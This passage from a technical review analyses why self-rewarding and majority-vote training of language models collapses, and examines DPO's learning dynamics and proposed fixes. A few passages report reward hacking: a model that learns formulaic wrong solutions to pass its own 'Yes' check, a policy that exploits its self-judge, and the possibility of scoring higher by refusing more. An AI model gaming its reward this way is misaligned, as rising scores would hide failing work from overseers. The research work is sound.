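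Wang and colleagues propose a training method that deals only with sampling error. Like ScPO, it builds DPO pairs from the votes. When the vote on a prompt is split, it gives more weight to pairs that the policy already orders the same way as the vote, which tends to make the update smaller. It also stores the solutions to a problem once all the samples agree, and trains on them again if a later vote contradicts them. The method equalled or beat the best of three earlier methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, including two in which every method collapsed.

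### Why the number of problems matters

He and colleagues also trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. Repeating the smaller sizes with three random seeds gave the same pattern. Wrong majorities alone do not explain this result. Repetition cannot have caused the collapse either, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

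Even bad labels did little harm to the model's general performance when the training set was small. In one run, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. The model learned those wrong answers, but its scores on two other sets of problems still improved. This is compatible with the collapse on AIME25, where Wang and colleagues tested the model on the same 30 problems it had trained on. With a small training set, the damage seems to be limited to the problems in that set.

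He et al. suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Their evidence is that the KL divergence from the starting model reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But a twofold difference seems small for separating a stable run from a collapsed one.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism, in which vote rewards act through parameters that the model uses for every problem. Some of these parameters move all its answers in the same direction, such as towards a particular number. The rewards from every problem add up in these parameters, so they can push the model towards giving the same answer to different problems.

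Ding's simplest version has N yes-or-no problems. Each has its own parameter, and one shared parameter moves all the answers towards "yes" or all towards "no". With a vote among three samples, a problem that the model answers "yes" with probability p receives an average push of

p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive, towards "yes", when p is above one half. Suppose p is 0.6 on half the problems and 0.4 on the other half. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, and they cancel in the shared parameter. Now suppose that chance moves all the problems slightly towards "yes", to about 0.65 and 0.45. The pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. They no longer cancel, so the shared parameter moves further towards "yes", and the imbalance grows.

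This feedback works only while the model is uncertain. Once p is below 0.21 or above 0.79, the push weakens as confidence grows, and the imbalance starts to shrink. The result is a race between the problems' own parameters and the shared one. Each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, so with more problems it takes longer to become confident in separate answers. The shared parameter gets the signal from all of them and does not slow down. Collapse therefore begins at a critical number of problems, approximately

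N_c = ln(1/s) / (λ² × ln[F_max/F₀]),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, s is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F₀ is the push at the start and F_max is the largest possible push. Halving λ roughly quadruples the critical number.

Ding tested the formula in simulations in which the initial majority was right on 80% of the problems. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62 for the preferred answer, the critical number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near 80% below that number, but above it the model gave every problem the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%, while the vote reward rose almost to its maximum. The critical number happens to be close to the 512 problems in the Qwen experiment because of the λ chosen. It rose sharply with the model's initial confidence, from 189 at a starting probability of 0.54 to 8,740 at 0.75. When the starting probability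 was above 0.79, the simulated model never collapsed.

Ding got more direct evidence from a small neural network trained to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves always reversed the answer, so no parameter could push every answer the same way. This version never collapsed. Adding a shared bias brought the collapse back, and almost every run failed once the bias was strong enough. The ordinary network also collapsed more often when it trained on more problems or when its initial answers were less certain.

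The theory was less good at predicting which networks were safe. Measurements taken before training showed almost no risk for one confident network, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Rewarding the network for a balanced mix of "yes" and "no" also failed as a remedy. It stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but the network learned an arbitrary balanced rule instead, and accuracy still fell to chance. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The account fits the pattern that He and colleagues found and explains why size should matter, but nobody has yet measured the shared parameters in a model like theirs.

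### Collapse as a test of the starting model

He and colleagues used the collapse to compare models. They trained seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families with majority votes and recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1%. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models in the ordinary way, so it could help developers choose a model before an expensive run.

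The evidence is thin, however. Three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups. The researchers also define the accuracy of the rewards by comparison with the correct answers, so applying their definition requires an answer key, although they say the test requires no correct answers. A developer without an answer key would have to find another sign of collapse.

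### Checking instead of voting

Votes and confidence reward an answer for being common or probable, whereas a check can reward a rare answer if it is right. He et al. compared the two approaches on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and valid expressions are easier to check than to find. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. For each attempt, the model was prompted again to judge whether its expression was correct, and this verdict was the reward.

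Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with average log-probability. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate, as the policy began producing expressions that the check wrongly approved. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct expressions rose throughout.

He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, along with running code or using a proof checker. That label is misleading here because the model did the checking itself, without being told which expressions were correct. In Huang and colleagues' terms, it is still sharpening, with a better self-reward. The rules of arithmetic determine which expressions are valid, and the model could already apply those rules to a finished attempt. If only one attempt in eight is valid and the other seven share the same mistake, a vote rewards the mistake, but a working check rewards the valid expression.

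The quality of the check depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two versions of the checking prompt. The instruction-tuned model of the same size improved with both, and its accuracy rose from just above 60% to more than 80%.

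## Why do self-rewarding loops collapse?

In the Countdown experiment, the models' accuracy at checking their own answers dipped and then recovered, but the judges in self-rewarding loops do not always recover. One reason is that the model uses the same parameters to write answers and to grade them. An update meant to improve the answers therefore also changes the judge, which then labels the data for the next round.

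Zhu and colleagues analyse a single training step. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on the answers, and g_j the gradient of a loss that measures the judge's mistakes. A small step of size η that reduces the first loss changes the second by about

−η × (g_a · g_j).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the judge improves along with the answers. If wrong labels make the answer gradient oppose the judge's, the same step makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues found that gradients from trusted labels mostly agreed with the judge's gradient, while those from a failing loop often opposed it. The mathematics covers only one step, so experiments are needed to find out whether the damage builds up over several rounds.

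### Measuring the judge's reliability

Zhu and colleagues track the judge with self-reward fidelity:

fidelity = average of [1 − |o(x,y) − r(x,y)|].

Here r is the model's score for an answer and o is a trusted grader's score, both between 0 and 1. The average is over prompts x and over answers y sampled from the current policy. If the model scores an answer 0.9 and the grader scores it 0.6, that answer contributes 0.7. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree.

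Fidelity can fall even if the judge stays the same, because the policy may start writing answers that the judge is bad at assessing. High fidelity also doesn't always mean that the judge can tell a better answer from a worse one. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that approves everything has a fidelity of 90%.

### Damaging the labels on purpose

To test whether low fidelity causes the decline, Zhu and colleagues altered the labels in the first round of a loop. Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from a safety data set and judged each of its answers safe or unsafe. Answer quality was the share of answers approved by GPT-5, the trusted grader. Before training, answer quality was 89.9% and fidelity was 84.8%. The researchers lowered fidelity by flipping a random share of the correct labels, or raised it by correcting some of the wrong ones.

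With the labels unchanged, three rounds raised answer quality to 92.2% and fidelity to 91.1%. Correcting wrong labels raised answer quality to as much as 95.6%. Flipping correct labels soon removed the benefit. Answer quality rose by only 0.3 points when initial fidelity was about 81%, and fell by 13.3 points when it was 72%. At an initial fidelity of 17%, answer quality fell to 11.6%.

Bad labels would harm any preference training, so this result alone does not show that the loop makes things worse. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a control with a frozen judge. Both versions had the same first round, including the damaged labels. After that, one version used the current model as the judge, and the other used a copy of the initial model while the policy kept training. The table gives the changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures are the totals minus the later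 changes.

| Initial fidelity | First round | Next two rounds, shared judge | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At a fidelity of 72.1%, nearly all the damage came after the label changes had stopped, and only with the shared judge. At 76.3%, the answers improved in the first round before getting much worse, so a good first round is weak evidence that a loop is safe to continue.

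With unaltered labels, freezing the judge lowered answer quality in this task only slightly, from 92.2% in the ordinary loop to 91.5%. A shared judge can improve, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' original loop, but here that improvement added less than a percentage point.

The fidelity a loop needs depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% fidelity on the same safety task, and with no errors added, its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. It improved only when corrections raised its initial fidelity to about 80%. On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen3-4B started at 78.5% fidelity and still improved slightly. Changing only the loop's prompts could also turn a stable run into a declining one.

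GPT-5 is also a model and may share some of the judge's errors, but replacing it with a small safety classifier for the final grading changed answer quality by at most one point in the setting Zhu and colleagues tested. A larger concern is that the judging instructions accept any harmless answer to a harmless question, whether or not it helps, so a model could improve its score by refusing more often.

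### When the two answers become alike

A loop can also run out of useful pairs. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y_c|x) − ∇ log π(y_r|x)],

where m is the margin in implicit reward. The two terms in the brackets are the directions that make the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r more probable. If the answers are nearly alike, so are these directions, and they cancel. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* gives a proof that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the hidden states of the two answers. The proof assumes that each answer corresponds to exactly one hidden state and that the gradient changes smoothly between them.

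Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states of the chosen and rejected answers moved closer together, and the gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. DPO had improved the model's worst answers along with its best ones.

This explains a plateau better than a collapse, since a gradient of zero leaves the model unchanged. In the same run, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 kept rising, from 10.99% after the first round to 19.69% after the fourth. Similar answers could still do harm because they are harder for the judge to rank, so more of the labels are likely to be wrong. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so the training steps may stay large even as the labels become mostly noise.

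The proposed remedy draws the chosen and rejected answers from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the current model grades them all. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model grades one of these above the chosen answer, the new answer replaces the old one. The current model then trains on the updated pairs, and the future model is discarded.

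Each round trains two models, so two rounds of this method were compared with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.94% with this method and 19.92% with ordinary self-rewarding. Most of the gain came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds with those but no future model reached 25.73%.

The benefit varied with model size. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the length-corrected win rate rose from 35.57% with ordinary self-rewarding to 38.70%. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, it barely changed, from 3.37% to 3.41%, although the uncorrected rate rose from 3.42% to 8.20%. This suggests that the small model mainly learned to write longer answers.

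The method restores the contrast between the answers but does not make the judge more reliable, because the current model still grades every answer. According to the paper, the method also needs ordinary self-rewarding to produce at least some improvement. The initial model's answers become more off-policy with every round.

### Trusting labels that two versions agree on

Other methods try to limit the effect of bad labels. In Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, the loop compares the current model's rankings with those of the model from the previous round. Both versions rank five answers to each prompt by implicit reward, and the agreement C is the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order. If they agree on seven of the ten possible pairs, C is 0.7. The loss, with C averaged over all the prompts, is then

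C × (DPO loss) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss with the two answers swapped).

A larger margin always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. With this loss, the gradient is zero when the policy's implied preference for the chosen answer equals C. For C = 0.7, that happens at a margin of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The less the two versions agree, the smaller the preference the policy learns.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3 with five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. The table shows average accuracy. "Ordinary" means self-rewarding with the same implicit rewards but without the agreement term.

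| Round | Ordinary | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.24% | 80.24% |
| 1 | 80.99% | 81.72% |
| 2 | 80.71% | 83.37% |
| 3 | 79.32% | 83.65% |
| 4 | 75.55% | 83.08% |
| 5 | 68.59% | 82.73% |

The stability is clear, but the reason for it is less clear. Wang and colleagues report an average agreement of only 0.39 in the first round, when the comparison ranking came from the initial model's raw probabilities. Under the formula, agreement this low gives the swapped pairs more weight than the original ones. Accuracy still rose, so trust in reliable labels can hardly explain the gain.

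Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. By the second round, C had reached 0.92, but the trained models ranked no more than about 70% of test pairs correctly. Two versions one round apart share many errors. A weaker starting model also gained less. Two ordinary rounds lowered Llama-2's average accuracy from 49.35% to 40.08%. With CREAM it reached 50.51%, far below the 59.35% it reached with an external reward model and the tasks' own answer labels.

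### A teacher that changes slowly

A frozen judge avoids drift but cannot improve. As a compromise, *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the policy's. After each training step, the teacher moves a fraction of the way towards the policy, starting at about 1% and falling to 0.01%. At 1%, the teacher takes about 70 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the policy, and at 0.01% it takes about 7,000.

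The method uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. For each problem, the teacher writes eight solutions, and the policy gets a reward for matching their majority answer. This makes it harder for the policy to get rewards by agreeing with itself. In one example from ordinary majority voting, a trained model correctly worked out that the answer was 142 but gave 0 as its final answer, presumably because 0 had become its standard reply. A teacher that changes slowly would not start giving that reply straight away, so the policy would get no reward for it at first.

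Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the model with a slow teacher reached 91.89%, compared with 85.14% for training with the correct answers and 64.06% for ordinary majority voting, which collapsed. On MATH500, a harder set, training with the correct answers did best at 83.6%, followed by the slow teacher at 77.8% and majority voting at 73.4%.

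The teacher needs to change during training. With Qwen3-8B-Base and the same training problems, using a fixed teacher lowered the GSM8K score from 94.01% to 88.40%, and the accuracy of the teacher's labels stayed almost flat throughout training. This loss is much larger than the 0.7 points in Zhu and colleagues' safety task, perhaps because the mathematics models had more room to improve.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without a separate teacher. In this version, the model samples answers to a question and to a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. Training stayed stable on one dataset but collapsed on the 14,000 problems. Both labels still came from the current policy, so a habit that affected its answers to both wordings could earn rewards.

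### Protecting the judge during updates

Zhu and colleagues leave the labels alone and change the update. At the start of each round, they take 16 fixed questions with answers and calculate how the judge's verdict on each depends on the model's parameters. For the safety task, the verdict score is log P("safe") − log P("unsafe"). The gradients of these scores show which directions in the parameters affect the judge most directly. If Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, a proposed update Δ becomes

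Δ − αQQᵀΔ.

Setting α = 0.5 halves the part of the update that would change the judge's verdicts and keeps the rest. For example, if the judge depended only on the first of two parameters, an update of (3, 4) would become (1.5, 4).

This projection helped most where ordinary self-rewarding failed. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% under ordinary self-rewarding, but finished at 84.4% with projection and 56.4% with CREAM. CREAM's use of agreement between rounds therefore slowed the decline but did not stop it. For three models that were already stable, projection lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points. It added about 2.4% to the running time for Llama-3.1-8B.

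In a declining run with Llama-3.1-8B, projection raised final answer quality from 74.5% to 85.2%. Removing the same number of random directions raised it only to 79.9%, so the choice of directions matters, but using a frozen judge raised it to 87.7%. The 16 questions can be used to identify which updates affect the judge, but not whether those updates improve or harm it. Zhu and colleagues later checked the removed parts against trusted labels. In the declining run, 76% of what projection removed would have harmed the judge. In a stable run, 40% would have harmed it and 45% would have improved it.

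### A small amount of outside information

All these stabilisers still use labels from the model, so they may not remove an error that the judge makes consistently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a judge that merely changes during training from one that can no longer tell good answers from bad. It suggests comparing the judge's scores with those of a fixed, stronger judge or with human labels.

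Such a comparison can require few labels. Zhu and colleagues estimated fidelity from random samples of 32 labelled answers. The estimates averaged 90.5% for a stable run and 73.3% for a declining one, close to the full results of 91.1% and 74.4%. Individual estimates typically varied by three or four points, so a sample of 32 can reveal a large drop but could miss a small one.

A few correct answers can stabilise training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when its own evaluation of its solution was "Yes". After prolonged training, it learned to write formulaic, incorrect solutions that passed this evaluation, and its accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented this collapse.

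## Why does DPO learn little from answers the model would not write?

Whole answers from a stronger model or a person could give a policy much more outside information than a few verdicts on its own work. DPO can train on such answers without any change to the loss, but the training signal may fade long before the policy could write anything like them. The reason lies in the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived, which scales the push on both answers by βw, where

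w = σ(−m) and m = β × (rise in log π(y_c|x) − rise in log π(y_r|x)).

DPO measures each rise in log-probability from the reference policy's value, so the weight w starts at 0.5 whether the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 or −400.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen answer starts with a log-probability of −400 nats. Training raises this by 50 nats, while the rejected answer's log-probability does not change. The margin m is then 5, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. The chosen answer is now e⁵⁰ times as likely as before, but its probability is still only e⁻³⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵², so the policy will never produce it.

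If this answer has 200 tokens, their average probability has risen only from 0.14 to 0.17. To reach 0.8, a plausible average for the model's own writing, the answer's log-probability would have to rise by about 355 nats in total, at which point w would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Small corrections are much easier to learn. If an expert replaces one word with another that the model gives a probability of 0.001, the new word's log-probability has to rise by about 7 nats to make it likely, and w is still 0.33 at the end. Lowering β also helps, though it ties the policy less closely to the reference policy. With β at 0.01, w is still 0.38 after a rise of 50 nats.

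The DPO margin also grows quickly for unlikely answers. A language model scores every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01 but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.9. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also notes that updates are stronger for answers with low probabilities. An unlikely answer can therefore gain many nats of log-probability early in training, which shrinks DPO's weight on the pair while the model is still very unlikely to write that answer.

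### Are some answers impossible to learn?

Yang and colleagues, who had GPT-4V correct a model's image descriptions, go further and argue that a policy can never learn an answer to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Their argument rests on the KL divergence, which contains a term π(y) × log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for every answer y. This term grows without bound if π_ref(y) approaches zero while π(y) stays positive. They therefore fine-tune the model on the corrected answers before DPO.

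But a softmax model gives every string some probability, so the cost is always finite. Moving a probability of 0.1 onto the answer at −400 nats changes the KL divergence by

0.1 × (log 0.1 + 400) + 0.9 × log 0.9 ≈ 40 nats.

With β = 0.1, this takes about 4 units of reward. In a related result, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a policy that minimises the DPO loss gives zero probability to an answer in the training data only if the reference policy does too.

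The penalty for moving away from the reference model can still outweigh the gain in reward. For the ideal policy to give this answer a probability of 0.1, its reward would have to be about 40 higher than that of the alternatives. A reward gap of 2, which corresponds to people preferring the better answer 88% of the time, raises its log-probability by only about 20 nats, from −400 to −380. It is therefore too strong to say that the model could never learn to give such an answer, but in practice DPO learns little from answers that are unlike the model's own throughout.

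This limit comes from the KL-penalised objective, which DPO shares with reinforcement learning. PPO is also limited, because a policy cannot receive a reward for an answer it never samples, although Yang and colleagues say PPO avoids the problem by sampling from the current policy.

At the start of training, when off-policy answers can do harm as well as good, DPO gives them as much weight as any others. In their later work on P²-DPO, Zhang and colleagues claim instead that DPO gives such answers no gradient at all. They reason that the implicit reward becomes infinite as its denominator, π_ref(y|x), approaches zero, which makes the weight zero. But the numerator is equally small at the start, so the implicit reward is zero and the weight is 0.5. Yang and colleagues give the same initial weight, and say that it falls only after the policy changes.

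### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In the example above, training made the chosen answer more likely. Often, though, the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls during training even as the loss falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same decline on test data, so it is not confined to the training pairs.

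The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and β is 0.1. Raising the chosen answer to 0.9 and leaving the rejected one unchanged gives a loss of 0.65. Halving the chosen answer to 0.2 and cutting the rejected one to one in a million gives a lower loss of 0.29.

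Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, explain how an update can lower the chosen answer even though one part of it pushes that answer up. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

|g_c|² − g_c · g_r.

The first term is the direct effect of training on the chosen answer, and the second is a side effect of making the rejected answer less likely. The two answers share a prompt and often many words, so the dot product of their gradients is often positive. If |g_c| is 1, |g_r| is 2 and the dot product is 1.5, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −0.5 and the rejected answer's by −2.5. The margin grows by 2, even though both answers become less likely.

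Razin and colleagues found that the chosen reply can become less probable during training even with one prompt and one-word replies. They trained models to prefer one reply over another to a statement like those in a personality test, and recorded the largest fall in the chosen reply's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference taught | Probability of the chosen reply | Notable replies that gained |
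|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |

They call the last case benign because the probability went to replies with the same meaning. In the other three, some of it went to replies with a different or opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement.

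The cause is how a model scores tokens. Each token has a list of numbers, and its score is the dot product of this list with the model's hidden state. In a toy example, the first number represents negativity and the second mildness, with "No" at (2, 1), "Never" at (3, 0) and "Yes" at (−2, 1). Teaching the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, (−1, 1). This changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains more than either, because "No" is less negative than "Never" and "Yes" is less negative still.

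For longer answers, Razin and colleagues predict displacement with a similarity score, S_c · S_r − |S_c|², where S_c and S_r are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the fall in the chosen answers' probability.

The effect can undo safety training. When the researchers used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this more effectively than adding a loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability.

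Displacement can also happen with on-policy data. Razin and colleagues' analysis and experiments include pairs the model wrote itself, and two answers from the same model can be very similar. With on-policy data, the model starts out more likely to write the chosen answer, but training can still make that answer less likely.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so other answers must gain what the chosen and rejected ones lose. Which answers gain depends on how likely the rejected answer was. A gradient step that makes a token less likely lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows what one large step does:

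| Token | Before | After pushing down the least likely token | After pushing down the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

When training lowers the probability of the likely token A, that probability spreads among the other tokens. Lowering the probability of the unlikely token D frees very little, yet A gains a great deal, mostly from B and C. Researchers call this second result the squeezing effect. Off-policy rejected answers make it a particular risk because they contain many tokens like D. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) links the effect to falling probabilities for both answers in a pair and to models that repeat the same phrases.

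Mouiche and Bahi measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small open model, after DPO on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 on average, so a typical one became about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.35, while that of the model's most probable outputs rose by 5.85. Because the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew by 14.45, the training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the margin.

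The effect varied greatly between models. On the same data, chosen answers fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B's rejected answers fell by only 0.88, so training had barely changed its preferences, which makes the small fall in its chosen answers less reassuring. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's chosen answers rose by 1.13. None of these runs included a comparison between off-policy answers and the model's own, so they do not show how much of the fall came from off-policy data.

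Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, compared on-policy and off-policy data in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. They represented on-policy answers with an initial probability of 0.12 and off-policy answers with 0.02. When both the chosen and rejected answers were on-policy, the best answer's probability peaked at about 0.6 and the two unseen answers gained little. The problems were more severe when either or both answers were off-policy. They explain that a rejected answer with a higher starting probability takes longer to approach zero, so training has more time to raise the chosen answer's probability.

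The Pythia results fit the squeezing effect better than their suggestion that the lost probability scatters at random among unseen answers, since unrelated answers fell by 27.55 while the most probable outputs gained. Their claim that the gradient on the rejected answer becomes enormous holds for the derivative of the loss with respect to the answer's probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. But training changes the scores, and the derivative with respect to the answer's log-probability has size βw, which shrinks.

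Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability widens the margin just as raising the chosen answer's does, so either change shrinks the weight w. If the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 50 nats and the chosen answer's stays the same, w is again 0.007, and the policy almost stops learning from the chosen answer even though that answer is no more likely than before.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, reduces the push on rejected answers that are already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio in the loss by

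g = σ(50 × (s − 0.1)),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. At s = 0.2, g is 0.99 and the loss is almost unchanged. At s = 0.02, g is 0.02, so the rejected answer has almost no influence. The margin then grows more slowly, which keeps the weight on the chosen answer higher for longer.

The next table compares the method with ordinary DPO and two older alternatives, IPO and Cal-DPO, on Pythia-410M. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target margin, and Cal-DPO adds terms that pull each implicit reward towards a fixed target. The figures are changes in log-probability, except for the margin, which is the difference between two such changes.

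| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Cal-DPO achieved most of the improvement without a gate, which suggests that limiting the growth of the margin matters more than the exact method used to limit it. It is less certain that the answers themselves improved. Model judges chose the gated versions in 52.0% to 68.7% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts.

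### When DPO and reward-based training agree

The unlikely chosen answer also matters for a more basic claim about DPO, that it aims at the same policy as reinforcement learning with a reward model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a different group from the one behind the support argument, say that this is true only under a condition. Let d(π) be the log-probability that a policy gives the chosen answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one, and let Δr be the difference in reward. The ideal policy satisfies

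d(π_opt) = d(π_ref) + Δr/β.

The condition requires d(π_opt) to be positive for every pair, so d(π_ref) must exceed −Δr/β. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 2, the reward adds 20 nats to d(π_ref). If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 10 nats, the ideal policy favours the chosen one by 10. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 30, the ideal policy still favours it by 10, despite its lower reward. Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods have different goals in that case. Reward-based training stops when d reaches −10, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

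The ideal policy can prefer the worse answer, as they say, but this alone does not separate the two methods. They acknowledge in their appendix that the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign of d(π_opt). If many people compare the same two answers and 88% prefer the first, the data contain both orderings, and the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 2, which also gives d = −10. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when both the reference policy and the distribution that supplies the answers give every answer some probability. If preferences also follow the Bradley-Terry model, that optimum is the policy that reward-based training aims for.

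The methods do give different results when each pair has only one label, as is common in practice. A wider margin then always lowers the loss, so nothing in the loss stops DPO at −10 or any other value. But this is equally true of pairs that meet the condition. The proof that the goals differ relies on the benefit of a wider margin, not on the condition failing.

If the reference policy is poor, the loss can be low while the trained policy still prefers the wrong answer. In the example that starts at −30, suppose training raises d to −10. The margin is then 2, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13 and the weight is down to 0.12, yet the policy still favours the rejected answer. The DPO loss measures improvement over the reference policy, and a preferred answer that starts far behind can improve a great deal without becoming more likely than the rejected one.

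Yang and colleagues estimate that 45.5% of pairs in one data set fail the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average Δr/β was 0.20, which implies a reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then prefer the chosen answer 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale. If the reference policy's log-probability gaps follow a normal distribution, a reward gap of 2 would lower the failure rate to about 30%. Length also affects the figure. At a probability of 0.8 per token, an extra 100 tokens lower an answer's log-probability by 22 nats, so many of the chosen answers may have lower log-probabilities than the rejected ones simply because they are longer.

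The researchers also deliberately worsened the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.23%, 15.48% and 15.98%, respectively. Their method, which adds a margin to the loss, reached 27.60%, 27.35% and 24.34% from the same starting points. This suggests that DPO has trouble recovering from a bad reference policy. However, training also started from the damaged model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a bad reference from that of a bad starting point.

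### What the model can learn without writing the answer

So far, this section has measured learning by the probability of a complete answer, but a policy can learn from an answer without ever reproducing it. The same parameters produce all of a model's text, so an update on one pair also changes the probability of other answers. To first order, the log-probability of a third answer z changes in proportion to g_z · (g_c − g_r), where g_z, g_c and g_r are the gradients of the log-probabilities of z, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. z becomes more likely if it shares the features that distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one.

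Suppose a model opens 5% of its answers with a direct verdict, while the chosen answers, written by a stronger model, all open that way. Raising the model's share to 50% adds 2.3 nats to the log-probability of that opening. With β = 0.1 and no other changes, DPO's weight on the pair would fall only from 0.5 to 0.44. The model would then open half of its own answers with a verdict, but the log-probability of a chosen answer that started at −400 nats would have risen only to about −398.

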